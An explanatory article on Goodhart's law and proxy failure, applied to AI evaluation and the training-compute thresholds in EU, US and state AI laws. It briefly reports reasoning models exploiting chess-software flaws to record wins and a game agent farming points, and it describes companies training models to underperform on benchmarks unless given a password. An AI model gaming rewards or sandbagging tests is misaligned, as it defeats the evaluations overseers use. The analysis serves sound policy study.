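# When measured quantities stand in for quality in AI evaluation and compute reporting

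## What a proxy measure is and how it fails

A proxy measure is a quantity that people count in place of a property they cannot count. School inspectors use test scores to judge learning, and central banks have at times used the money supply to judge future inflation. In artificial intelligence, the properties that worry lawmakers most, such as how dangerous a model is or how well its developer has tested it, are at least as hard to observe as learning. Laws, company policies and audits therefore rely on countable quantities, such as the number of operations used in training, a score on a standard test, hours of testing, or a percentage of computing power. Any of these can rise while the property it stands for stays the same or gets worse.

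The target quality is the property that a rule is meant to address or a reader wants to know about, such as the chance that an AI model helps someone break into a hospital's network. A proxy is a countable quantity that stands in for the target quality. One example is training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, which some laws use to decide which developers have extra duties.

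Drift happens when changed circumstances break a proxy's connection to the target quality, without anyone trying to move the proxy. For example, when developers find ways to get the same skill from a model with less compute, a fixed compute threshold starts to miss models that its drafters wanted to catch. Gaming means deliberately moving the proxy without a matching change in the target quality. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers told reasoning models such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1 to beat a chess engine. A recorded win was the proxy for playing strength, and the models often got one by exploiting flaws in the chess software once the opponent looked too strong to beat legally.

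A quota is a required minimum, such as 100 hours of red-teaming (deliberate attempts by testers to make a system misbehave) before a model goes on sale. A reporting requirement appears weaker, because the developer must publish how many hours its testers spent, but the number can be small. The requirement has an effect only if somebody reads the report and reacts.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

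The best-known name for the trouble with proxies, Goodhart's law, comes from British monetary policy. Around 1970 the Bank of England asked one of its economists, Charles Goodhart, to find out whether the demand for money in Britain was predictable, and it seemed to be. Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?* that the Bank used his result to argue for lifting the direct credit controls that the main banks had worked under more or less continuously since 1939. If the demand for money was stable, the Bank could rely on interest rates alone. The controls ended in 1971. In 1972 and 1973 broad money (a total that includes interest-bearing bank deposits) grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain, and the equation for it broke down within a couple of years of being estimated, though the equation for narrow money held up. Other developed countries had similar breakdowns, and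 the equation that failed worst was almost always the one for the central bank's preferred indicator.

Goodhart made this point in a joke, now better remembered than the equation, for a conference in Sydney in 1975. He wrote that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...".

His own explanation of the breakdown was that the reform encouraged banks to compete for deposits by offering much better interest rates, to the point where some borrowers could arguably take out a loan, put it straight back into a bank deposit and come out ahead. This is closer to drift than to gaming, because nobody was trying to fool the Bank's statisticians, although the regulator's own reform caused the drift. Critics at the time offered the simpler explanation that monetary policy was too loose. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, makes the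 related point that the law concerns real regularities that depend on the institutions in force when the data were collected, not spurious correlations.

The relationship between a proxy and its goal can also break without harming the goal. From 1979 the Thatcher government made a target for broad money the centrepiece of its financial strategy, although the Bank of England had warned that the relationship was not reliable enough. In one month of 1980, after another control was removed, broad money grew by nearly 5 per cent, more than double the Bank's forecast, and it kept growing fast. Inflation still fell at about the rate the government had wanted.

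The American psychologist Donald Campbell independently reached a similar idea. His statement is usually dated to a 1979 journal article, but the paper was printed earlier as Campbell (1976), *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, and he had presented a version of it in Hungary in 1974. Campbell held that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressures to corrupt it, and the more likely the indicator is to "distort and corrupt the social processes" it was supposed to track. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the third version, which most people quote under Goodhart's name, in a 1997 article on audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

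Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern make three different claims. Goodhart's is that a correlation breaks down when an authority relies on it. The damage is only to the correlation: broad money stopped predicting incomes, but incomes themselves were unaffected. Campbell's claim is that the activity being measured can suffer too. When teachers drill pupils for a test, the score becomes less informative and the teaching may also get worse. He adds that the harm grows with the weight that decisions put on the indicator. Strathern's sentence drops the statistics and makes the failure nearly all or nothing, which makes it memorable but, taken literally, too strong. Her own example is milder: the more universities come to expect an upper-second-class degree, the less useful that degree is for telling students apart.

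### Four ways for the link to break

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes a regulator who cares about a goal but cannot observe it, and so accepts every state of the world in which some metric exceeds a cut-off. The paper distinguishes four ways this can fail.

Regressional failure needs nothing but an imperfect measure. Let the proxy P equal quality Q plus noise N, where Q and N are independent and both follow normal distributions with mean zero. The expected quality of something that scores p is then

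E[Q | P = p] = p × var(Q) / (var(Q) + var(N))

The fraction is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in quality. If quality and noise have equal variances, the fraction is one half, and a score of 3 implies an expected quality of 1.5. If the noise has only a quarter of the variance of quality, the same score implies 2.4. This happens even when nobody cheats and nothing changes after the measure comes into use, because choosing high scorers means choosing lucky ones along with good ones. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable for any inexact metric. It is also the mildest form of proxy failure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of rational agents, describes it as seemingly the easiest form to beat, because anyone who knows the two variances can apply the formula and discount the score. The discount also preserves the ranking,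 so a system that scores 3 still has a higher expected quality than one that scores 2.

Extremal failure occurs when selection pushes a proxy into a range where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. Sometimes that relationship was a simplification that fit the cases people had seen, as a straight line can fit a short stretch of a curve. In other cases the world works differently past some point. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design tolerance, so the damage at its top readings is worse than ordinary readings would predict. A compute threshold runs this risk whenever the evidence behind it comes from models much smaller than the ones it governs. The formula for regressional failure does not correct for this. *Embedded Agency* treats extremal failure as more frightening than regressional failure because behaviour can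 change sharply and with little warning.

In causal failure, the regulator acts on the system instead of selecting from it, and this action breaks the link between the proxy and the goal. For example, coaching pupils in general test-taking skill makes their scores on two tests correlate less closely, while altering their marks changes only the metric. Similarly, if an AI company's best-tested models happen to have the longest safety reports, management might order longer reports, which would not by itself improve the testing.

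Adversarial failure requires a second party, the agent, with its own goal. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the regulator's metric is the regulator's goal plus an error, X. The agent sees this and promotes cases in which its own goal multiplied by X is large, because both are strongly positive or both are strongly negative. The regulator then selects for a high metric, which favours positive X, and so chooses the cases that suit the agent. A developer could do this without falsifying anything, by learning which kinds of model score too high on a safety test and submitting the profitable ones. Manheim and Garrabrant also classify the "cobra effect" as adversarial failure. It is named after a supposed bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras.

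*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a response to the blog post from which the four categories come, objects that the regressional kind does not resemble what the original law described, and that "adversarial" is too broad to be much use. Both complaints seem fair. What happened to broad money in 1973 was not regression towards a mean. And a court that has to tell fraud from compliance will get no help from a category that includes both a forged test log and a shrewd choice of which model to submit. The categories are more useful for diagnosing why a measure fails. If the measure was poor from the start, the remedy is a better measure. If the range or the circumstances have changed, somebody has to re-estimate the relationship. If people are working to the number, re-estimating will not solve the problem, because they will work to the new number too.

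### When effort follows the measure

An organisation can damage the target quality while reporting every figure honestly. The standard account is Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model, an employer wants a worker to do two tasks but can measure only one, and pays a wage plus a bonus per unit of measured output. The worker weighs the bonus against the strain of the work, and effort on one task makes effort on the other more tiring. If the employer raises the bonus, the worker does more of the measured task. The unmeasured task then becomes more tiring and still earns no bonus, so the worker does less of it.

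The model also gives the point at which the bonus stops being worth paying. Write C₁₂ for the rate at which effort on one task makes the other more tiring, and C₂₂ for the rate at which the unmeasured task becomes more tiring as the worker does more of it. Each extra unit of measured effort then displaces C₁₂/C₂₂ units of unmeasured effort. If B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of one more unit of each, a positive bonus pays only when

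B₁ > B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂

This inequality does not depend on how accurate the measurement is. Even with a perfect measure of the first task, the bonus does harm if the work it displaces is worth more than the work it adds. But C₁₂ can also be negative. For example, careful record-keeping may make faults easier to find, in which case rewarding the records increases both record-keeping and fault-finding.

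An invented example shows the same thing for a quota. A firm has 120 units of money to spend on testing a model. An hour of deep testing costs 3 units and finds 1 flaw, while an hour of shallow testing costs 1 unit and finds 0.1. Without a quota, the firm buys 40 deep hours and finds 40 flaws. If a rule requires 100 hours of testing on the same budget, the best the firm can do is buy 10 deep hours (30 units) and 90 shallow ones (90 units), which find 10 + 9 = 19 flaws. The firm reports 2.5 times as many hours of testing but finds less than half as many flaws. Between 40 and 120 required hours, each additional hour reduces the number of flaws found by 0.35.

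The result assumes that the budget is fixed and that the firm was already spending well. To keep finding 40 flaws under the 100-hour rule, the firm would need about 167 units, so a regulator who could make it spend that much would at least not reduce safety. The rule improves testing at a negligent firm. Suppose such a firm would have spent only 12 units, on 4 deep hours, and found 4 flaws. Forced to log 100 hours, it buys 100 shallow ones and finds 10 flaws, though the same 100 units would have found 33 in deep testing. Whether the quota helps therefore depends on how many firms of each kind there are, which the regulator cannot learn from the count of hours.

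### Why thresholds attract a crowd

Many rules set a threshold and treat everything on one side of it differently, rather than rewarding a quantity unit by unit. This produces an unusual cluster of reported values just on the favourable side, a pattern that economists look for in tax data and call bunching.

Suppose a law applies to any model trained with 100 or more units of compute. Complying costs the developer 10, and giving up one unit of compute costs 1. A developer who had planned a run of 104 gains by trimming it to just under 100, which costs little more than 4 and saves 10. A developer who had planned 130 would have to spend more than 30 to save 10, so they keep their plan. Every plan between 100 and 110 ends up just below the threshold, and a chart of reported values would show a spike there and an empty strip above it. To measure the effect, a statistician fits a smooth curve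 to the values far from the threshold and counts how many more cases are in the spike than the curve predicts. If the duties grew gradually with compute, there would be no such spike, because no small change would save a large sum. When the threshold is a minimum to be met, such as a pass mark or a quota of hours, the spike is at or just above it.

A spike is good evidence that people are responding to the threshold, but weaker evidence of how they are responding. One developer may have trained a smaller model, which could reduce the risk a little if compute tracks risk in that range. Another may have trained the model it always intended and left some operations out of the count. Telling these cases apart requires a back-check, which is an independent repeat of the measurement. The method also needs many data points. Tax authorities can fit a smooth curve to millions of returns, but there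 may be too few training runs near any compute threshold to show whether they cluster there.

### Whether every proxy must fail

*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024), an article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, is the most ambitious attempt to explain all this with one theory. It opens with Hanoi in 1902, where French officials paid first for rat corpses and later for rat tails. Residents delivered thousands of tails, but rats without tails turned up around the city, and some people began to breed rats.

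John and colleagues call such cases "proxy failure". They involve a regulator with a goal, agents whom the regulator rewards or selects, and a proxy on which the reward depends. The regulator uses a proxy because it cannot observe the goal directly, cannot foresee every consequence of what the agents do, and needs a single scale on which to rank them. The proxy comes under pressure when the reward matters to the agents and the system is complex enough that some actions raise the proxy without serving the goal. The regulator hopes that agents will do more of what serves both, but even if nobody intends it, agents drift towards whatever raises the proxy with the least effort, sometimes at the expense of work that served the goal but that the proxy did not capture. John and colleagues apply the theory to addiction, where drugs raise a chemical signal that the brain uses as a stand-in for value.

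Their claim is more careful than Strathern's slogan. They use "failure" to mean a divergence, which may be partial, and write that the pressure does not guarantee it. They also concede that their claim that more complex systems make divergence more likely still needs rigorous testing.

One of the commentaries published with the article points out that decision heuristics, the rules of thumb people use to choose quickly, also rely on proxies, but feedback does not make them fail. It suggests that this may be because the regulator and the agents want the same thing. If so, the theory is missing a third condition, that their aims conflict. An engineer who wants to find flaws, for example, has no reason to log hours of shallow work, even if they are easy to log. Another commentary denies that two of the article's biological examples are failures, and stresses how much depends on the resources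 needed to produce a signal.

Statistical results also suggest that optimising a proxy does not inevitably make it fail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, meaning how common very large errors are. Under their weak law, pushing the measure further is useless, and under their strong law it does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, add a benign case. Maier and colleagues summarise the work as showing that optimising stays useful when the goal has a heavier tail than the error, and that results worsen as the error's tail becomes the heavier one.

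Suppose one model in a thousand has a faulty log that adds 100 points to its score, while ordinary scores rarely pass 5. Every model that scores above 50 then has a faulty log. If the fault has nothing to do with quality, picking the top scorer is no better than picking a model at random. It is worse than picking at random if the fault comes from a shortcut that also lowers quality.

With thin tails, by contrast, selecting for high scores can still raise quality even when the correlation between score and quality weakens a great deal. If both variances in the earlier formula for normal distributions are 1, the correlation is 0.71 across all systems but only about 0.31 among those that score above 3. The average quality of that selected group is still about 1.75, compared with 0 for the whole population, and a higher cut-off would raise it further. Someone who looked only at the correlation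 would wrongly conclude that the measure had failed.

Maier and colleagues draw a gloomier conclusion for general-purpose AI. Human preferences are too complex to write down, so the error can grow along any of the many dimensions that the training objective leaves free, and nobody can tell in advance where the breaking point lies. They regard the harmful regime as a plausible default and want a limit on how hard developers optimise. Their best-known illustration is a program trained on a boat-racing game, which learned to circle endlessly collecting points and never finished the race. Their argument is a reasonable case for caution but weaker as a prediction, because the theorems cover particular families of distributions, as they acknowledge, and not knowing the shape of a tail is different from knowing that it is heavy. The argument also doesn't carry over directly to compliance. Training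 searches an enormous space for anything that raises the number, whereas a firm with an hours quota has a few options, although its staff may know well what the quota fails to measure.

A proxy can survive pressure under fairly specific conditions. If the regulator only selects, the proxy's errors must have thin tails, and its relationship to the target quality must still hold in the range the regulator selects from. If people respond to the measure, the easiest way to raise it must be to improve the target quality. Some biological signals meet this condition because they depend directly on the trait, so an animal cannot fake them. A test of unseen programming problems comes close if the only practical way to score higher is to solve more of them. The effort that goes into the measure must also come from new resources, or from work worth less than what that effort adds. John and colleagues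 point out that a proxy can inflate, as school grades have, and still carry information about who is better than whom.

They add that a proxy's divergence from the real goal stays within bounds when the regulator is itself under pressure to reach that goal. In remarks published by the University of Bonn (2023), one of the authors names competitive markets as one source of this pressure. A public authority often faces the opposite incentive. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person note reposted by a central-banking blog, Goodhart observes that authorities who have set a target often want to show that they have met it, and may look away when they notice manipulation. For example, an agency that has promised its minister 100 logged hours for every model has little incentive to find out that 90 of them were shallow.

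## Training-compute thresholds in AI law

Several laws use training compute to single out the most advanced AI models. They measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each an addition or multiplication of two numbers. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, when there is no model to test.

### Counting the operations

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a large body of text. Engineers estimate the compute this takes with a rule of thumb:

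training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. For each token, the computer multiplies each parameter by a value and adds the result to a total, which takes 2 operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters then takes about 4 more operations per parameter.

Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

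6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The 70-billion-parameter model is below the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A model with 405 billion parameters, about the size of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, takes 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train on 15.6 trillion tokens, nearly four times the threshold. The smaller model would cross the threshold only if trained on about 24 trillion tokens. A model's total size can also be misleading. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those parameters count in the calculation. A model with 600 billion parameters that uses 40 billion at a time needs 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train on 15 trillion tokens, less than the 70-billion-parameter model.

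The other method starts from the hardware and multiplies the number of chips by their speed and running time. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, use the example of an Nvidia A100, which can perform at most 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, it would perform 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. Chips in real training runs spend part of their time waiting for data, so the estimate also needs a utilisation rate. At 40 per cent utilisation, about 10,000 A100s would take 13 weeks to reach 10^25 operations.

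An outside auditor can compare the two results to check a declared figure. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, lists this comparison among the ways to verify such figures. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30 per cent, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. A developer who reports 9 × 10^24 in good faith may therefore have used almost 1.2 × 10^25.

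Deciding which operations to count is harder. In 2024, Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training, the long first stage of text prediction. They reasoned that the scaling laws linking compute to performance describe only that stage, and that developers fine-tune the same model so often that re-measuring it each time would be impractical. Fine-tuning also used little compute, usually about 1 per cent of the pre-training total and at most about 14 per cent in the large models they knew of. The EU's count is broader. Recital 111 of its AI Act, an explanatory passage, covers every activity intended to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning and synthetic data generation (using one model to write training text for another). California's law also counts the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Post-training has since grown far beyond 1 per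 cent of pre-training compute, so the broader count has proved the better choice.

### What each threshold triggers

The main legal lines differ by a factor of a thousand.

| Rule | Line in FLOP | What a developer above the line must do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23, plus the ability to generate language, or images or video from text | Document the model, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data | Duties since August 2025 |
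| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 | Also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, maintain cybersecurity | Duties since August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Notify the government, report on security, share red-teaming results | Revoked January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Publish a transparency report and report serious incidents; with annual revenue above $500 million, also publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
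| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Broadly similar duties, after amendments that brought it close to California's law | Takes effect January 2027 |

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Erben and colleagues explain as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training compute exceeds the EU's higher threshold, 10^25 FLOP. According to Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks. The provider can contest the classification, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

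Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the threshold when better algorithms or more efficient hardware make this necessary. The threshold was still 10^25 on 27 July 2026, after a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*). In April, Bertuzzi (2026), a reporter for the news service MLex, wrote that experts and EU governments had urged an update but that the Commission had not committed to one.

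The lower EU threshold, 10^23 FLOP, comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which are not legally binding. The Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" and allows exceptions in both directions. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP exceeds the threshold but is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech. A model below the threshold still counts as general-purpose if it can perform a wide range of tasks well. The Commission chose 10^23 as typical of a model with a billion parameters, which by the rule of thumb implies about 17 trillion training tokens. It changed the figure it had first proposed after deciding that several of the models used to set it, which academic groups and non-profits had built for research, were not representative.

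Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes a provider too if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the original figure is unavailable, the cutoff is a third of the legal threshold, which is a third of 10^23 for general-purpose models and a third of 10^25 for those with systemic risk (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*). A Commission spokesperson told The Stack that businesses making only small modifications should not carry all the obligations (*Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*). The one-third rule applies only to downstream companies. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, further training by the original developer belongs to the same model's lifecycle, so the developer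 cannot restart the compute count by calling the result a new model.

### The argument for a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds as an initial filter for regulators to pick out models for closer inspection. Compute correlates with capability, is easy to calculate and is known early. It also tracks cost, so small firms are mostly unaffected, and a cloud provider could confirm the figure without seeing the developer's secrets. Once a model exceeds the threshold, the regulator learns that it exists and the company has to spend money on understanding its risks. Heim and Koessler say that tests of the model itself, rather than compute, should generally determine which safeguards it ultimately needs.

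They accept that other measures track risk more closely, including effective compute (the raw count adjusted for better algorithms), capability tests and direct estimates of risk. A threshold could also use perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. But a filter has to work early and cheaply, and nobody can count a model's users before its release or test the model before it exists. Erben and colleagues reach the same conclusion and recommend that compute thresholds pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models rather than track a fixed level of capability.

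When a compute threshold is used as a filter, missing a dangerous model is a more serious error than flagging a harmless one. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold has to do some unnecessary testing, and the regulator can excuse the model later, but the regulator may never look at a dangerous model below the threshold. The case for using compute as a filter therefore depends mainly on how often dangerous models fall below the threshold.

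The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that compute is a doubtful proxy for risk and that thresholds may soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler reply that she overlooks the purpose of thresholds, which is to choose which models to examine and doesn't require an exact measure of risk. This answers her first point better than her second, because an outdated threshold fails to pick out the right models. Heim and Koessler also concede that better algorithms weaken the link between any particular threshold and risk, although they expect this to happen gradually.

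A newsletter essay from early 2024, Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, argues that compute thresholds have a problem with incentives. American banking law puts heavier duties on larger banks, but banks generally want to grow, so staying small to avoid those duties conflicts with their other interests. AI developers already want to use less compute because it costs money, and a threshold gives them another reason to do so. Heim and Koessler answer that, with a given architecture and training algorithm, cutting compute also cuts capability and therefore risk. They count better algorithms as normal progress in the field, not as circumvention. That distinction is reasonable for judging whether a developer has cheated, but the reason for a model's improvement doesn't matter to a regulator who wants to know what models just below the threshold can do.

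In 2025, the expert group that advised California's governor on frontier AI recommended against using compute alone. California's legislature then combined its compute threshold with a revenue test for the heaviest duties. The revenue test keeps costs off small firms, but revenue is an even weaker indicator than compute of what a model can do, and a small company with a very capable model gets the lighter duties. Heim and Koessler suggest adding measures closer to the target quality, such as capability tests to catch the most capable models or the number of users to catch the most widely used.

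### Drift

Nobody knows exactly how fast better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability, and small differences in the rate compound. Suppose a capability now takes 10^25 FLOP, the EU's systemic-risk threshold. If the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 each year, the capability would take 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP after three years. If it falls by a factor of 6 each year, the capability would take 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold for general-purpose models. This would happen even if no developer tried to avoid either threshold.

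Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, measured a related trend in more than 5,000 openly available language models. The size a model needed to average 35 per cent across six standard tests fell about tenfold in a year. Puri warns that developers may have tuned some models to do well on the tests without making them more useful. Smaller models also don't always take less compute to train, since by the rule of thumb a model a tenth as large needs just as much if it is trained on ten times as much text. The result shows directly that capable models now take less compute to run, but only suggests that they take less to train.

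Regulators could correct for steady progress in pre-training by adjusting the threshold periodically. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks compute, argues that this will probably not be enough because the training process is changing. Its article, written with staff of Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, makes three objections to current compute counts.

Some operations add much more capability than others. OpenAI's o1 model probably began as its older GPT-4o model and received extra training in step-by-step reasoning. Epoch AI thinks this took less than 10 per cent as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training, but the figure is a guess because OpenAI has not confirmed how the two models are related. With the extra training and more reasoning time per answer, the score on a test of graduate-level science rose from 48 to 77 per cent, and on the hardest group of problems in a mathematics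 test from 50 to 95 per cent. R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a clearer case. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 10 to 71 per cent after reinforcement learning that used a fifth as much compute as pre-training.

The DeepSeek figures show a weakness in the EU's one-third rule. If a downstream company had bought the base model and done the same training, it would have used 20 per cent of the original compute, well below the 33 per cent that would generally make it a provider. The Commission chose the rule to spare firms that make small changes, but training that uses relatively little compute can still change a model substantially.

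When Epoch AI wrote, reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training was growing four- to fivefold a year. Reasoning training cannot keep growing that fast for long. If it starts at 10 per cent of pre-training compute, one tenfold increase makes the two stages equal, and after that it can grow only about as fast as the developer's total budget. A count of all training compute may then become a fairly good guide to spending again. It would still add operations of unequal value, and Epoch AI points out that researchers poorly understand how much each type contributes or how the types interact.

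Epoch AI also objects that many counts leave out some of the compute developers use. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a large "teacher". An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capability with 3 per cent of the training compute. A count that covers only the student's training leaves out the large run that trained the teacher. Regulators' counts also omit the compute used to train reward models, which grade answers during reinforcement learning. The EU counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, but the revoked US order did not. Generating such data took about a quarter of the pre-training budget of Microsoft's phi-4, though Epoch AI calls that an extreme case.

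A remaining objection to training-compute thresholds is that they don't account for capability gained after training. A model can do more if its user lets it work longer on each problem, or connects it to a web browser and a place to run code. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, makes a general model a much stronger programmer by giving it tools. None of this changes the training total, so a model can become more capable over time while its legal status stays the same.

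Even so, Epoch AI does not recommend abandoning compute as a regulatory measure. Developers decide roughly how much to use before training, auditors can check the amount afterwards, and the companies that spend the most will probably continue to produce the most capable models. Heim and Koessler take a similar position, but Epoch AI adds a warning that the compute regulators count may account for a shrinking share of what makes a model capable.

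The newest model from a leading company is not always the one trained with the most compute. Outside analysts estimate that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, than GPT-4.5, released that February, though OpenAI has not published either total. OpenAI probably put more effort into reasoning training on a smaller base model because this gave a better return than another very large pre-training run. A legal threshold could still cover both models if both totals are far above it. The reversal is a bigger problem for anyone who ranks models by compute or defines the frontier by the largest run. It may be temporary, since the totals should rise again once developers scale up reasoning training.

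#### Harms that were always below the line

Training compute was never a good proxy for harms such as disinformation and phishing, so thresholds can miss them even without drift. Puri estimated the computing power needed to run disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning and deepfake campaigns with models of fewer than 30 billion parameters, basing each campaign on a past case. He found that ten V100 chips, an older Nvidia type that sells second-hand, would provide more computing power than his upper estimate for each campaign. He concedes that nobody has fully proved that models of this size can carry out all of the campaigns successfully. But he cites a 2023 experiment in which people recognised faked images only about 60 per cent of the time, even though the model that made them had fewer than a billion parameters.

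Lowering the threshold would not help much, because a limit low enough to stop the harmful campaigns would also stop ordinary work. Puri compared the campaigns with tasks such as predicting protein structures and training recommendation systems, and every ordinary task he examined needed more computing power than the campaigns did. Heim and Koessler argue that a compute threshold should be only one part of AI law, and that other rules have to deal with dangerous small models. The revoked US order set a separate threshold of 10^23 for models trained on DNA or RNA data, as Hyperdimensional notes. A lower threshold is easier to justify when it covers one type of model whose danger lawmakers can describe.

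#### Whether the line should go up or down

Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold if the aim is to cover every model above a fixed level of danger, but growing training budgets are a reason to raise it if the aim is to watch the few most advanced models. Heim and Koessler give further reasons for raising it, such as evidence that models just above the threshold are harmless, or the arrival of many smaller companies that would find the duties a heavy burden.

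The EU's legal test compares a model with the most advanced ones, which favours raising the compute threshold as those models improve. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that Erben and colleagues recommend raising it to 10^26 FLOP, with regular reviews. But a model that posed a systemic risk in 2024 can still do the same things in 2026. Raising the threshold makes sense only if the authorities have since learned that such models are manageable, or if society has become better at dealing with them.

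### Gaming

In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) describe how a company could comply with the letter of the EU Act while defeating its purpose. They call this "avoision", meaning conduct between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion, and classify it by the part of the law it exploits.

A company can try to stay outside the Act altogether. It might, for example, run its models abroad, have people there turn the outputs into decisions that affect Europeans, and then argue that nobody uses AI output in the EU. It can also claim an exemption by presenting commercial work as research, or by releasing a model as "open source" without the parts that others would need to use it. Or it can accept that the Act applies and aim for a category with lighter duties. Yew and colleagues compare this with a 2001 Chrysler vehicle, which the company imported as a passenger car,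 saving tax, and then stripped of its rear seats so that it counted as a light truck under easier environmental rules.

The compute threshold belongs to this last group. Yew and colleagues describe three kinds of "FLOP-gaming". A developer could build a smaller model that performs as well as a larger one. It could distil a model above the threshold into one below it. Or it could spread training over many devices, including some it can't access, which makes the total very hard to measure and gives the developer an excuse for not knowing it. They also describe ways to exploit the Act's other test of systemic risk, which relies on benchmarks. A company might report only tests on which its model scores poorly, or train the model to underperform unless the user enters a password.

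Only hiding or obscuring the total is clearly gaming. A smaller model that matches a larger one may result from good engineering, and companies distil models mainly because small ones are faster and cheaper to run. Meta, for example, distilled the smaller Llama 4 models from the larger Behemoth. A distilled model just below 10^25 FLOP would look the same whether its developer wanted lower running costs or fewer legal duties. To tell the difference, an investigator would need evidence of intent, such as internal messages or a training run that stopped earlier than planned. Legislators can avoid the question of motive by counting the larger model's compute toward the distilled model's total, though this would also cover companies that weren't trying to avoid the law.

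There is little evidence that companies avoid the EU AI Act in these ways. Yew and colleagues describe how companies could do so, but they found little documented avoidance and relied largely on precedents from other fields. They do not name a developer that kept a model below 10^25 FLOP to escape the duties. The Act was still new when they wrote, and the EU could not enforce its rules for general-purpose models until August 2026.

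Bunching just below the threshold would be hard to detect. Only about 30 publicly available models were above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025, too few to plot a reliable curve, and many of the compute figures are estimates by outsiders. A 30 per cent margin of error would obscure any cluster even if every developer reported honestly. Only developers whose plans are close to the threshold have much reason to cut compute to stay below it, and the Commission's power to designate models below the threshold weakens that reason.

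Outsiders could in principle check the compute that developers report, but such checks are not yet routine. Ansari writes that regulators in the EU and the UK, and in the US under the revoked order, all relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical means of checking them. Cloud companies already record chips, hours and power use for billing, so an auditor could compare these records with a developer's claim. The records do not cover developers that own their data centres, and if a developer splits a run between several providers, no single provider has records of the whole run. In one set of tests, software that examined power use and network traffic recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work. Counters built into chips could close some of these gaps, but Ansari cites an estimate that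 chip makers would need 18 months to 4 years to develop them and another 4 years to get them into wide use. Heim and Koessler are right that outsiders can verify compute more easily than risk, but regulators have barely used this advantage so far.

### How many models will cross the lines

A fixed threshold covers more models every year as training budgets grow. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They first projected the world's total AI compute, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year, an average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, with the lower given three times the weight. They then assumed that 40 per cent of the total would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028. They divided this training compute between large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. Their median forecasts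 for the cumulative number of models above each threshold are as follows, with 90 per cent intervals for the final year.

| Line in FLOP | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 45 | 77 | 117 | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 | 7 | 24 | 47 | 81 (45–148) |
| 10^27 | 0 | 2 | 10 | 27 (9–56) |

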